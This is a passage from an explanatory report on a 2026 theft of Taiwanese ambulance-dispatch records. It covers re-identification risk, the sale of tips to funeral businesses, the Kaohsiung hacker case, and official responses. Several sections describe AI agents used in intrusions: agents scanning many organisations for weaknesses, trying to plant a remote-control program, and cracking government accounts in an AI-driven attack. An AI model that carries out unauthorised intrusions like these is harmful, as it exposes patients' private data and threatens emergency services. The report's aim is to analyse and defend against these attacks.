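The Enforcement Rules also limit the Act to living people, so it may not cover many records of cardiac arrests. 臺北市政府主計處's *市政統計週報 (第1350號)* (2025), a bulletin from Taipei's statistics office, reports 1,253 patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest from January to August 2025, of whom crews and hospitals resuscitated 473. Most of the others presumably died. Their records were personal data while the patients were alive but probably stopped being so at death, which is about when a funeral business would want the records. The records may still concern living relatives, for example if they show where a widow lives.

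### An invented example

In an invented example, a dispatch record shows that an ambulance went to a lane of 40 households at 2.40 a.m. for a suspected cardiac arrest, and that the case is closed.

| Information | Possible households | What a reader of the record then knows |
|---|---|---|
| The dispatch record alone | 40 | Someone in the lane probably had a cardiac arrest that night |
| A neighbour saw the ambulance outside a building with eight flats | 8 | The patient was probably in that building |
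| Lights came on on the third floor, which has two flats | 2 | The patient was in one of two homes |
| The crew carried out an elderly man, and only one of the flats has an elderly man living in it | 1 | Who the patient was, and that his heart had probably stopped |

A death notice could replace the last three steps. If it names a man from the lane who died that morning, it narrows the 40 households to one without a neighbour's help.

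The neighbour already knew who had left in the ambulance, and he learns why from the record. This may not matter much after a death, which the family will announce anyway. It would matter a lot if the record showed an overdose and the family had told everyone the man had fallen.

The match could be wrong if the lane had two calls that night or the man in the notice died elsewhere, but Taipei's statistics show how unlikely this is. The city's crews went out 384 times a day in the first eight months of 2025, and the 臺北市政府主計處 figures imply a population of about 2.4 million. If 40 households hold about 100 people and calls are equally likely everywhere, the lane would have a callout about every two months and a cardiac arrest about every 13 years. A lane with many elderly residents would have more of both, but two calls on the same night would still be rare.

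The example depends heavily on what "street-level" means, but The Hacker News uses the term without defining it. Taipei addresses have several levels below the district: road, section, lane, alley, number and floor. In its rules for hiding personal data, 臺北市政府 (2020) tells city departments to keep the road and section and mask everything below. A record that gives the lane is therefore more precise than the city normally allows in what it publishes. But if "street-level" means the road and section, the dispatch system may already have removed the rest.

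A section of a main road might have 3,000 households. At the same rates it would get more than one callout a day, so a neighbour could no longer match an ordinary ambulance call by its date alone, though the exact time would still help. Cardiac arrests would occur only about once every two months, so a death notice that mentioned the road could still lead to the right record. Masking the address therefore protects most patients fairly well, but people with rare emergencies much less.

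How much a record reveals depends just as much on the response type. Taipei's published categories for ambulance patients include seizures, cardiac arrest and a group for behavioural emergencies and mental disturbance. 臺北市政府主計處's *市政統計週報 (第1310號)* (2024) shows that these three made up about one in 18 of the patients crews took to hospital in the first ten months of 2024. About 80% fell under sudden illness, traffic injuries or falls, which reveal little more than the sight of an ambulance does. It is not known whether the stolen records use these categories or only separate ambulance calls from fires.

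Even a detailed response type records only what the dispatcher suspected. Someone with low blood sugar can seem confused or aggressive over the phone, so the call might be recorded as a mental disturbance. A neighbour who correctly identified the person from the record could then believe they had a condition they don't have.

### Research on times and places

Much of the research on this kind of re-identification uses phone location data. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) that four known times and places would single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million. De Montjoye and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that the figure was 95% for 1.5 million phone users.

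These figures overstate the risk from a dispatch record. Phone data link all of a person's movements, so each known time and place rules out more people. A dispatch record gives a single time and place, and nothing in the four reported fields links two calls by the same patient. Repeated calls could still be linked by their pattern. If a short lane has five seizure calls in a year, they probably concern one person, and a neighbour may well know who.

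Studies that match hospital records to newspaper stories are a closer comparison. In *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), Yoo, Thaler, Sweeney and Zang collected the names of people whose hospital stays had made the local news in Maine and Vermont, then looked for them in hospital data without names. About 28% of the people in Maine and 34% of those in Vermont matched exactly one record.

The hospital data included details such as age and sex, which nobody has reported in the Taipei records. But a dispatch record has the time of the incident, and news reports of crashes and fires often give the time and the road. The same method would probably work for many accidents in Taipei, although the news reports may already include most of what the records contain. It would work less well for illnesses at home, which are more private and rarely make the news.

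### The patient data from 2018

The ECG readings on the exposed patient platform can reveal much more about a person's health than a dispatcher's entry can. An ECG can show a heart attack, an abnormal rhythm or a pacemaker. It can also show signs of some inherited heart conditions, which a patient's children may share. ECG readings also fit the legal definition of medical data much better than a dispatcher's entry does.

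Software can also extract more information from an ECG than a doctor normally would. In 2019, Attia and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify a patient's sex from a standard ECG about 90% of the time and estimate age with an average error of about seven years. Removing age and sex from a patient's file therefore doesn't fully hide them if the ECG remains. Ambulance crews sometimes record a simpler trace with fewer electrodes, which would probably make these estimates less accurate.

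An ECG can identify a person too, but only if it is compared with another ECG already linked to a name. In a 2025 paper on re-identifying anonymised health data, Macierzanka and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two ECGs came from the same person. Matching gets less reliable as the collection grows because more people in it will have similar traces, so a single match in a large collection could easily be wrong. An emergency also makes matching harder, because a heart attack changes the trace.

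Few people have an ECG labelled with a stranger's name. Hospitals, some insurers and companies that sell smartwatches with heart sensors do, so the risk would grow if one of them were also breached. A neighbour or relative could identify a patient much more easily from the video.

Published accounts mention ambulance video but not where the camera was, so it is unclear what the footage reveals. A camera inside the ambulance could show the patient's face and the crew at work, perhaps with the patient's chest bare for an ECG. It might also record a relative giving the patient's name and medical history. A camera facing the road would mostly show traffic, and perhaps the patient's front door.

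The data's age reduces some of the risk. Many patients will have moved since 2018, and one night's blood pressure reading is a poor guide to someone's health eight years later. But epilepsy and inherited heart conditions are often lifelong, and an employer might still care about an old overdose. ECG analysis software has also improved, so someone with a copy of a 2018 recording can learn more from it now than they could have then.

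The passage of time can also weaken a patient's legal position. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, a claim for compensation expires two years after the victim learns of the damage and who is liable, or five years after the damage occurred, whichever comes first. If someone copied a patient's file in 2019, that patient probably lost the right to sue in 2024, before the public had heard of the platform.

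### What cities already publish

Taiwanese cities publish a lot about ambulance work, but the data sets on their open data sites are mostly totals, so the theft of individual call records could still do further harm to privacy.

Taipei's ambulance statistics count callouts by district and type, including drug poisoning, carbon monoxide poisoning, mental disturbance and urgent childbirth. They don't include the street or time of a call. A separate data set from the Taipei City Fire Department (2020) gives monthly figures for resuscitation and defibrillator use. The department updates it every January, so some figures are about a year old when they appear. Taoyuan City Fire Department's *Taoyuan City Fire Emergency Medical Service monthly statistics* uses similar categories, and *108 Kaohsiung City Emergency Medical Report _ Statistics by Team* (2020) counts cases by squad.

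Unlike these totals, the stolen records include nearly everything needed to identify someone. The statistics might show that a district had one drowning in a given year, while the dispatch record would also show when it happened and on which street.

Some fire services have published more detailed information. Taiwan's open data portal lists *Disaster case files* (2015), a data set of fire service incidents updated daily, but the listing doesn't show how precise the times and places are. After the earlier hack in Kaohsiung, the city and the interior ministry published less. It is still unclear whether Taipei was showing individual calls to the public when BOSSAI copied its records.

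Seattle has for years published the time, type and address of its fire department's calls within minutes. Most medical calls appear under broad labels that don't name the patient's condition. This suggests that a city can publish times and places if it keeps the response type vague, though Seattle has also accepted that neighbours can see which homes an ambulance visited.

If Taipei had a similar public list with the same four fields, the privacy case against the theft would be much weaker. The attacker would have gained mainly a searchable history, which anyone could have built by saving the public page every few minutes. His legal position might improve too, because the Act lets people collect even medical data that has already been lawfully made public, though breaking into a system would still be a crime. But if the public list hid the lane or the type of illness and the API supplied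 them, the theft would have exposed details that the city had chosen to withhold to protect patients.

### Documented and possible harms

There are no public reports of anyone identifying a patient from the Taipei dispatch records or from the 2018 platform. The documented harm is that people have lost control of information about their emergencies, because a stranger has it and they can't get it back.

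Evidence of harm from similar data is better elsewhere. 監察院 reported that a squad leader and ten members of New Taipei's fire department leaked details of emergencies and deaths to three funeral businesses between September 2021 and July 2024. The businesses wanted the location to find the family, and did not need to re-identify anyone from a distance.

Criminals could plausibly use the Taipei data for fraud. A caller who knows that an ambulance came to a lane at 2.40 a.m. can pose as a hospital clerk and ask for a deposit. He would also need a phone number, which nobody has reported among the stolen fields, but he could get one from another leak. Blackmail is less likely because few records describe anything embarrassing and the attacker would have to identify each patient first. It could still do serious damage to the few patients whose records show an overdose or a mental health crisis.

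An abusive former partner who already suspects where someone lives could confirm it with a dispatch record. This would take only one record and no technical skill, but it would require access to the data, which nobody has reported seeing on sale. Some people might also hesitate to call 119 if they think strangers will read about it. No reported figures show this happening in Taipei, and it would be hard to detect because a small fall in calls could have many other causes.

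Patients may struggle to prove these harms in court. Under the Act, a court can award each victim between NT$500 and NT$20,000 if a public body's breach of the law led to the loss and the victims cannot prove the amount of damage. The total for one incident normally cannot exceed NT$200 million. If 85,000 people won such a claim, the cap would limit the average award to about NT$2,350.

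## Public safety and the sale of dispatch information to funeral businesses

Funeral businesses buy dispatch information to reach bereaved families before their competitors do. In their case against firefighters accused of leaking details of emergencies, New Taipei prosecutors said that the first firm to reach the place of death and speak to the relatives tends to win the funeral, according to a summary by the Control Yuan (監察院).

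### What a tip-off costs

The three firms in the New Taipei case allegedly paid most of the firefighters only when a tip brought in a funeral. The highest payment was NT$15,000 (about US$475). One firm paid NT$7,000 for an ordinary funeral and NT$3,000 if the family was poor, so the payment seems to have depended on what the firm expected to earn. Some firefighters also recruited colleagues and took NT$2,000 of the payment for each recruit's successful tip.

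| Source of the information | Alleged or proven payment |
|---|---|
| New Taipei firefighters | NT$3,000 to NT$15,000 for each funeral won |
| New Taipei police officer handling emergency calls | NT$60,000 a month |
| Kaohsiung hacker | Several thousand to tens of thousands of NT dollars a month |
| Hackers in the 2026 case | Not reported |

The police officer is the only person in the table known to have been convicted. A court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for selling details of deaths reported to the police on 110. He had received NT$2.34 million in just over three years.

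A single informant could bring in a lot of business. A squad leader in New Taipei's command centre allegedly received NT$695,000 over two years, at NT$5,000 to NT$10,000 per funeral. That implies about 70 to 139 funerals, or roughly three to six a month.

Focus Taiwan's *New Taipei firefighters indicted over bribes, leaks to funeral firms* (2025) puts the total the firefighters allegedly received at NT$1.279 million, while the Control Yuan (監察院) gives NT$1.541 million. The NT$262,000 difference equals the amount one firefighter allegedly received from one of the firms, so the lower total probably leaves him out.

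### From the 119 call to the scene

When someone finds a relative collapsed and calls 119, the operator enters the case into the dispatch system. A program that repeatedly checks the system for new cases soon copies the entry to the hacker's server, where a funeral business can read it.

The earlier Kaohsiung case best shows how funeral businesses use dispatch information. According to the Investigation Bureau, staff worked in shifts around the clock and watched for serious injuries and cardiac arrests. They checked the location on an online map or through public street cameras, and a salesperson went there to wait. Some arrived before the ambulance and handed out business cards.

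Investigators have published less about the 2026 case, but 張 reported the Bureau's allegation that the buyers could reach families immediately after a death.

A salesperson who leaves this early doesn't know whether the patient will die. Crews and hospitals resuscitate more than a third of Taipei's cardiac arrest patients, so a firm that sent someone to every reported cardiac arrest would often approach a family whose relative was still alive, perhaps while the crew was still treating the patient.

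### How quickly the information loses value

Nobody has published prices for dispatch information by age, so the values in this table are estimates based on how the trade works.

| Age of the information | Likely situation | Value to a funeral business |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | The ambulance is on its way or has just arrived | Very high, because a salesperson can get there first |
| About an hour | The patient is in hospital or has died at home | High, unless a competitor is already there |
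| Several hours | The family has probably spoken to a funeral business | Low |
| Several days | The family has probably chosen one | Close to zero |
| Years | The funeral is long over | None |

New Taipei's fire department evidently also thought the first few hours mattered most. After anti-corruption investigators searched for evidence in January 2024, the department stopped its stations and battalions from looking up a case until more than three hours after it closed.

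Whether the Taipei records could have been useful to funeral businesses therefore depends largely on how old the records were. If the attacker copied only old cases, a funeral business would have had almost no use for them. At most, the attacker could have shown them to a buyer as proof of access.

Continuing access to the API would have been much more valuable. Based on 2025 figures, resuscitation fails in about 98 of Taipei's cardiac arrests a month, so a seller who could see these cases as they opened could have offered several potential funerals a day. There is no public evidence that the attacker followed Taipei's cases in this way or sold any of the city's data.

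### How bereaved families were treated

報新聞 reported that police accuse Su, the unregistered funeral operator in the 2026 case, of posing as someone sent by a public office and charging high fees for work he never did. 三立新聞網 reported that he allegedly used the stolen information to hurry to the scenes of deaths and injuries and defraud the families there.

Early notice would have made the alleged lie more convincing. A family that has told only the emergency services about a death has some reason to believe a stranger who says the authorities sent him. Relatives in shock are also less likely to ask for proof or compare prices.

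Taoyuan's civil affairs department told 詹 that one warning sign is a funeral business asking relatives to apply for funeral facilities as if they were arranging the funeral themselves, which lawful businesses do not do. An unregistered operator presumably needs relatives to apply because he cannot apply as a business. Families can look up lawful operators on the website of the city's funeral services office.

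None of the November reports states how many families Su allegedly deceived, how much they paid or whether anyone finished the funerals. The reports also do not show that every buyer of dispatch information treats families this way. In the Kaohsiung case, the Bureau accused the funeral businesses of taking part in the hacking, but not of overcharging or failing to hold funerals.

### The modified radios

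Su allegedly used radios to overhear ambulance dispatches, which would have given him a second source of information independent of BOSSAI. The practice apparently predates this case, because 監察院 cites funeral businesses' purchases of radios with police and fire channels as one reason for its investigation.

A radio is less convenient than a feed from the dispatch system because someone has to listen to it, it only works within range of the signal, and it gives no searchable list of cases. But the messages arrive immediately, and listening leaves no trace in the dispatch system's logs. Funeral businesses could therefore still get early notice by listening to the radio, even if a fire department secured all its computers.

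The radios also make it harder to prove in a criminal case that Su used stolen data. If he turned up soon after a death, he could have read the dispatch record, overheard the crew or heard about it from someone else. Investigators would need to match particular deaths to entries on his phone or messages from the hackers, and then check whether he had a radio switched on nearby.

Taoyuan's fire department told 詹 it would regularly change its radio encryption settings. This suggests at least some of its traffic was already encrypted and that the department thought outsiders might have obtained working settings. None of the reports describes how much the radios could pick up.

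### The Kaohsiung case

The Kaohsiung hacker, Pan, was a 30-year-old former private ambulance driver. According to the Investigation Bureau, funeral businesses asked him in 2021 to study the National Fire Agency's dispatch systems, and he began to obtain information about callouts. The material he took from the contractor's test machine in 2022 let him intercept live cases, eventually from 21 cities and counties.

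Taiwan has only 22 cities and counties, so at most one was unaffected. The Bureau did not name the affected ones, and Taipei may have been the exception, since its fire department has stricter security requirements than most. But Pan probably had live information from Taipei well before BOSSAI copied the city's records.

He built a cloud platform to deliver the information and used a mobile phone as a data server. He had four funeral businesses as customers, and each gained an estimated five to ten extra funerals a month, the Taipei Times reported. A firm that paid him NT$30,000 a month, which is within the reported range, would have spent NT$3,000 to NT$6,000 on each extra funeral, about what a New Taipei firefighter charged.

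The National Fire Agency and Kaohsiung's fire department noticed something was wrong and restricted access to their systems, but Pan got around the new controls. The Bureau counted more than 30 million connections a year, or about one every second. If each connection checked one city or county, he could have checked all 21 about every 22 seconds.

The Bureau opened its investigation after a tip-off in August 2024 and searched Pan's home on 28 March 2025. It found the programs and equipment, and he admitted breaking into the systems on behalf of several funeral businesses. After two more rounds of searches in June, investigators questioned managers and sales staff from the businesses, a broker and two IT engineers. According to the Bureau, they all confessed. Pan was in custody, while the others were released on bail of NT$30,000 to NT$500,000.

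The often repeated figure of more than four years covers Pan's whole involvement. If he spent the first year studying the systems and collecting public information, the break-ins lasted closer to three years. The Bureau's account does not explain how he got his first callout information in 2021, so it is unclear when the break-ins began.

It is also unclear whether or when prosecutors indicted him. A 2025 Taipei Times article describes Pan as indicted, but it uses the same word for people who had only been questioned and released on bail. The Bureau's release of 1 July 2025 mentions his detention but not an indictment. Under the time limits for detention, prosecutors would have had to indict him by about the end of July 2025 to keep him in custody. None of these accounts reports a trial or a verdict.

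### What AI agents changed

Pan had live information from almost the whole country, and the Bureau's account of his case does not mention AI. The Bureau published pictures of programs he had written himself. An AI model may have helped him with some of the code, but he started in 2021, before capable AI coding tools were widely available. The New Taipei firms did not need to hack anything, because their informants could send them a message or share a password.

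Based on what investigators have alleged so far, the hackers in the 2026 case achieved less than Pan did. They allegedly got into the systems of the National Fire Agency and one city over about seven months. That comparison could change, because the Agency's systems may hold information from other places and investigators may still be examining the seized computers.

AI agents probably helped most in finding a way in. Pan spent a long time studying one family of systems, while BOSSAI's operator could send agents to look for weaknesses at hundreds of organisations at once. Many of the agents' findings were wrong, but a hacker who wants dispatch information needs only one correct finding. Agents could also help repair a feed faster after a fire service changes its system.

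AI would help much less after the break-in. An ordinary program can collect new cases every few seconds, as Pan's did, and a funeral business still needs someone to drive to the scene and talk to the family. The number of funerals also limits how much the trade can grow. AI's more likely effect is to increase the number of potential sellers, including people with less skill or patience than Pan. If so, arresting one hacker would interrupt the supply for a shorter time.

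### Dangers to the emergency service

Disruption of a dispatch system is the best-documented danger. Kaohsiung's system received abnormal connections from several organisations between June and August 2024, and the Investigation Bureau found that these connections affected its operation. The Bureau did not describe the effect, which could have ranged from slow screens to a loss of service, and no missed call or late ambulance has been reported. One connection a second is a light load for most servers, so sudden bursts or requests for unusually large amounts of data may have caused the problem.

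None of the reports on the 2026 case or the Taipei theft describes a similar disruption, though BOSSAI's scans and repeated login attempts could have slowed a weak system. Nobody has reported that an intruder changed or deleted a dispatch record either. That would be far more dangerous than copying one, because a wrong address could send the crew to the wrong street.

There is less evidence that funeral staff interfered with ambulance crews. Funeral staff in Kaohsiung reached some scenes before the ambulance, but neither the Bureau nor the Taipei Times reports that they blocked a crew or delayed treatment. They could easily have done so by accident. A salesperson at the door might distract a relative who was following a dispatcher's instructions for chest compressions, or the family might mistake him for a member of the crew.

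Attackers could also use dispatch information to find a particular person or address, such as a witness the police want to protect. None of the accounts of the Taipei, Taoyuan or Kaohsiung cases reports this. The funeral businesses sent staff to people's homes, but they were looking for deaths rather than for particular people.

The Control Yuan (監察院) was more worried about disasters and war. It warned that if outsiders could track where crews were sent during either, they might put the ambulance system at catastrophic risk. Live information would show where crews were busy and which areas had little cover, and an enemy could use it to choose when and where to cause more harm. The warning applies much less to old case records, though a large set of them might still reveal which areas are usually short of crews.

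Attackers can also disrupt 119 by flooding it with calls, without stealing any data. Kaohsiung received about 404 invalid calls a day in 2025, according to the city audit cited in *AI時代119面臨新型攻擊 林智鴻籲加強執法 遏止惡意報案癱瘓救災* (朱, 2026). In the first half of 2026, 1,109 calls came from a single landline. A city councillor warned that machines could make such calls on a much larger scale, and pointed to the Philippines, where the emergency line had received AI-generated prank calls. These calls have no known connection to BOSSAI, and better protection for dispatch records would not stop them.

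People might put off calling 119, and this is the hardest danger to measure. None of the accounts includes a case of this. But a family that calls an ambulance and finds a funeral salesperson outside may well suspect that the fire service tipped him off, and in New Taipei they could have been right. If they hesitated to call the next time someone collapsed, even a short delay could be fatal.

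## How the authorities and fire services responded

Taoyuan's fire department has given the fullest public account of its response to the hacking. The Taipei City Fire Department and the city government have made no known public statement about the stolen dispatch records, but they may have acted without announcing it. A city can take an open web page offline in minutes, and it may want to check its other systems before drawing attention to the one it has fixed.

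### Official statements and instructions

On 16 November, Taoyuan's fire department said it had changed the security of the connections between its systems after receiving intelligence about the attack, 張 reported. The article does not date the change, but the intrusions allegedly began in April, so the hackers may have had access for months before it. The department also listed monitoring, detection software and regular testing, but 張 clearly describes only the connection change as complete.

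Taoyuan's civil affairs department, which oversees funeral businesses, told 詹 that it would penalise unlawful operators under the law on funeral services and leave the hacking to the courts. This is the only announced measure aimed at the buyers' trade. It may do little to deter someone like Su, since an unregistered operator has no licence to revoke.

The National Fire Agency is an alleged victim in the case, but 張, 詹 and 報新聞 do not quote it. The Agency was already under pressure over earlier leaks. In its 2026 report on the New Taipei and Kaohsiung cases, 監察院, the Control Yuan, told the Agency to have the relevant bodies review their security and to report back. The Control Yuan thought every fire department in Taiwan appeared to meet the conditions for security grade B, although all but two were graded C. It rejected the Kaohsiung department's argument that an exception justified the lower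 grade.

The Control Yuan also criticised the Agency for leaving its 119 dispatch system off its list of core systems. In 2017, when the Agency wanted money to build the system, it had described the project as urgent for both central and local government.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which is responsible for government cyber security, had issued two relevant warnings before November. On 25 June its cyber security agency warned that some public bodies had network equipment whose management pages were open to the whole internet, with no limit on which addresses could connect, according to 三立新聞網's *政府機關網通設備外露 資安署示警* (2026).

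The second warning, *因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件* (2026), was broader. In this alert, which a university reposted on 31 August, Taiwan's national centre for sharing cyber security information told all agencies to look for systems that should not be online. Agencies had one month to shut down idle or retired systems and move test and backup machines to internal networks. They also had to isolate equipment that could no longer receive security updates, or set a date for replacing it.

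If Taipei's patient platform was a forgotten trial from 2018, the city should have shut it down by about the end of September. It is unclear whether the city missed that deadline, because nobody has published when BOSSAI's agents found the platform. Under the alert, each agency drew up its own list and reported the result to its own chief information security officer, so an agency could easily leave out a system it had forgotten.

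The articles by 張, 詹 and 報新聞 do not quote the digital ministry, whose role would concern the security of the systems, or the office preparing the data protection commission, whose role would mainly concern the patients.

### What Taoyuan's measures would and would not stop

The table compares Taoyuan's measures with three weaknesses: a missing login, an unchanged default password, and a radio channel that outsiders can hear.

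| Measure | Missing login | Default password | Overheard radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed connections between systems | Yes, if every request now needs a login | Partly, if fewer machines can connect | No |
| Log monitoring | Detects misuse but does not stop it | Detects misuse but does not stop it | No |
| Detection software on computers | Little help | Partly, after the intruder logs in | No |
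| Blocked addresses | Until the attacker changes server | Until the attacker changes server | No |
| Penetration tests | Yes, if the test covers the system | Yes, if the test covers the system | Only if the test includes radios |
| New radio encryption settings | No | No | Yes, on encrypted channels |

A dispatch system exchanges data with many others, such as hospital systems and crews' tablets. Each connection needs rules on which programs may connect, how the system checks them and what data they can request. Taoyuan has not published its changes. Requiring a login for every request would protect any connection that lacked one, and sending fewer details would limit the damage from a later theft. Neither would help much if an intruder took over a trusted partner's machine, because the intruder's requests would carry valid login details.

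Logs record who connected, when and what they requested. Staff or software can search them for unusual activity, such as one account opening thousands of cases overnight. This helps them discover a theft sooner, but only if the system records enough. New Taipei's patient record system did not fully log logins and searches until May 2024. Staff also shared accounts, so even a complete log would not have shown who had looked up a case.

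Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour, such as a web server starting a program that accepts outside commands. It might have caught the remote-control program that BOSSAI's agents tried to plant at the dispatch supplier. It would have been much less useful against the theft of Taipei's dispatch records, because the agents requested the data from an API and the server supplied it, which could look like normal server activity.

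The 2021 rules that 監察院 applied required bodies graded B to introduce EDR within two years, but did not require it for bodies graded C. Taoyuan's department was graded C, so it is going beyond the minimum. Taipei's department was graded B and should probably have had EDR already. The rules also required grade B bodies to use intrusion detection and to put a special firewall in front of core systems that serve the public. A well-configured firewall of this kind could limit a flood of API requests, but it might let through a slow series of ordinary-looking ones.

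Blocking an address stops traffic from one known server. An attacker who rents virtual servers can get a new address within minutes, so blocking mostly works against careless attackers and automated scans. An approved list is much stricter because it blocks every address not on it. The equipment in the ministry's June warning had no such restriction. Approved lists suit a link between a fire department and a hospital, whose addresses rarely change, but they are impractical for a website the public needs to use.

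In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with the owner's permission and report how they got in. They would probably find a missing login or a default password on the first day. But they normally test only the systems the owner has listed, so a forgotten platform could stay open through years of tests. An inventory like the one in the August alert would therefore have to come before the tests.

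Changing the encryption settings on a radio network shuts out listeners who have only the old ones, but it doesn't protect channels that carry unencrypted speech. The department also has to update every legitimate radio, since a crew with the old settings could lose contact. Su's alleged radios came preprogrammed with fire service channels, so if whoever programmed them can also get the new settings, the change will help only briefly.

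張's list does not mention replacing passwords or adding a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, though the department may have done so without announcing it. Either step would protect better against the use of a default password than most of the listed measures. Nothing on the list would stop a firefighter on shift from reading about a death and messaging a funeral business, as prosecutors allege happened in New Taipei.

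### Legal duties after a breach

After a breach, Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act requires public bodies to report the incident within government, and the Personal Data Protection Act covers notice and compensation for the people affected.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report the incident | One hour after learning of it |
| Control the damage or restore the system | 36 hours for the two most serious levels, 72 hours for the other two |
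| Submit a report on the investigation and improvements | One month after that |
| Tell the people affected | Once the body has established the facts, with no fixed number of days |
| Pay compensation | After a successful claim |

The first three deadlines come from rules that predate the Act's 2025 amendments, so the details may have changed. The rules divide incidents into four levels. The level depends mainly on whether an incident affects an organization's core work and how serious the effect is, according to a Control Yuan (監察院) report on a December 2022 attack on the school network in the city of Keelung. The theft of dispatch records would probably fall into one of the top two levels, because handling emergencies is a fire department's core work and the records are sensitive.

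Although Keelung's education department was the victim, the Control Yuan faulted it over how quickly it reported the attack, the incident level it chose, and how it handled finding the cause and recovering.

Incident reports go to other parts of government, which do not normally publish them, so Taipei's fire department could have met every deadline without the public knowing. If it first learned of the theft from the Acronis report on 4 November, its investigation report would have been due in early December.

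The duty to tell patients is weaker. Before lawmakers amended the Personal Data Protection Act in 2025, the duty applied only if a body had broken the Act and this had led to a theft, leak or similar harm. A public body that ran a patient platform without a login would very probably have broken the Act, which requires public bodies to protect the data they hold. But a body could take weeks to establish the facts before telling anyone. If contacting everyone would cost too much, it could publish a notice online or through the press, describing what had happened and how it had responded.

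Compensation rules are stricter for public bodies than for companies, which can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. A public body is liable for harm caused by its breach of the Act even if it was not careless, unless the harm came from a natural disaster or another event beyond its control. A city might argue that a criminal attack was such an event, but that would be hard to argue about a platform with no login.

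The Act treats a contractor that handles personal data for a public body as if it were that body, so the supplier of fire-dispatch technology may not count as an ordinary company. If the supplier's database held patient data, the database's unchanged default password could therefore lead to claims against the fire services that hired the supplier.

Patients must send a public body a written claim before suing it. Groups of 20 or more victims of the same incident can also authorise a qualifying non-profit organisation to sue for them. That would suit this kind of breach, because an individual award of a few thousand NT dollars might not cover a lawyer's fee.

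Taiwan's legislature amended both laws in 2025 and let the government decide when the changes would take effect. The cyber security amendments are probably in force, because the Control Yuan (監察院) described the 2021 rules in its 2026 report as the version that applied at the time of the earlier leaks. This suggests that newer rules have replaced them.

The data protection amendments require a body to tell people about a breach even if it has not broken the Act, and to report larger breaches to the data protection authority. These changes are less likely to have been fully in force in November 2026, because the commission due to enforce them was still a preparatory office when it ruled on Pingtung's ambulance data earlier that year. If they were in force, Taipei would have a clearer duty to tell patients, even if it had protected the dispatch system properly.

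### Containment, notification and accountability

From what has been reported, Taoyuan has done the most to stop the intruder's access and keep the stolen data from spreading. The arrests and seized computers will help if the suspects are the hackers, but they would help Taipei only if the same people took its records. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Taipei's exposed data has been closed off, which is the most basic step.

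New Taipei's fire department restricted access within two weeks of the anti-corruption investigators' search over the firefighter leaks on 25 January 2024. On 28 January, it limited ambulance tablets to cases from their own station. It set up individual accounts at the stations on 5 February and restricted the web version to selected office computers on 7 February. Automatic logging of searches was not in place until 16 May. These controls protected new cases but could not recover information the funeral businesses already had.

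Taoyuan's fire department acted on intelligence, so somebody evidently warned it, but none of the reports mentions a notice to patients in either city. It is still unknown whether Acronis warned the victims or the authorities, as The Hacker News pointed out.

Taipei could probably contact many of the people in the stolen records. Staff could match each stolen entry to the original call by its time and place, and the city's own records should include the caller's number. Contacting people this way has risks, because the caller may have been a neighbour or colleague rather than the patient. A letter about an overdose could also tell a family something the patient had kept from them.

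A public notice listing the districts and dates would avoid both problems. Anyone who had called an ambulance could work out whether the theft might affect them, and be more suspicious of a caller who claimed to be from the hospital. Patients on the 2018 platform may need individual notices, since their data is more sensitive.

The criminal case concerns the alleged hackers and the funeral trade. Nothing in the police or Bureau accounts suggests that it will examine why the fire services' systems were vulnerable, so it may not hold anyone accountable for allowing the weakness to continue.

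The earlier cases are only somewhat encouraging. New Taipei's internal auditors found in 2021 that staff were sharing accounts, but the department fixed this only after the 2024 search. According to the Control Yuan (監察院), the firefighters and police officers who leaked information were all frontline staff, and their employers disciplined most of them. The Control Yuan asked New Taipei and the National Fire Agency to make improvements and reply. This was a mild response, since it can also impeach officials and order formal corrective measures.

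For Taipei, a proper inquiry would have to establish who ran the patient platform, why it had no login and who should have shut it down. It should also examine the supplier contracts, because a fire department that outsources its software still needs to check that the contractor has changed the passwords.

### The July attacks on government agencies

The Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed another attack involving AI agents in August 2026, after the press reported it. In July, an attacker had mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* attributes these figures to the Israeli security company Dream.

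The ministry publicly confirmed the attack on 13 August, after a Financial Times story, and attributed it to overseas hackers, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reported that the ministry said its monitoring units had first noticed the activity in July. That was at least 13 days before the public confirmation.

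The official statement was reassuring but vague. It said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). That may mean they had removed the intruder and secured the accounts, but this would not bring back the personnel records. SC Media reported that Taiwan did not confirm which country was responsible, although many people suspected China.

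The authorities took longer to speak publicly about BOSSAI than about the July attack. They announced the criminal case 12 days after the Acronis report, and accounts of that announcement do not mention Taipei's records. They had good reason to wait at first, because publicity before the searches of 10 to 13 November could have led suspects to destroy evidence. The July attackers were overseas, so the ministry had less reason to worry about jeopardizing an arrest. It could also draw on its own monitoring, while Taipei's 119 system belongs to the city.

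Taiwanese law also keeps criminal investigations confidential, which limits what police and prosecutors can disclose. This rule probably wouldn't prevent Taipei from telling patients about a breach, since a notice doesn't have to name a suspect or describe the evidence.
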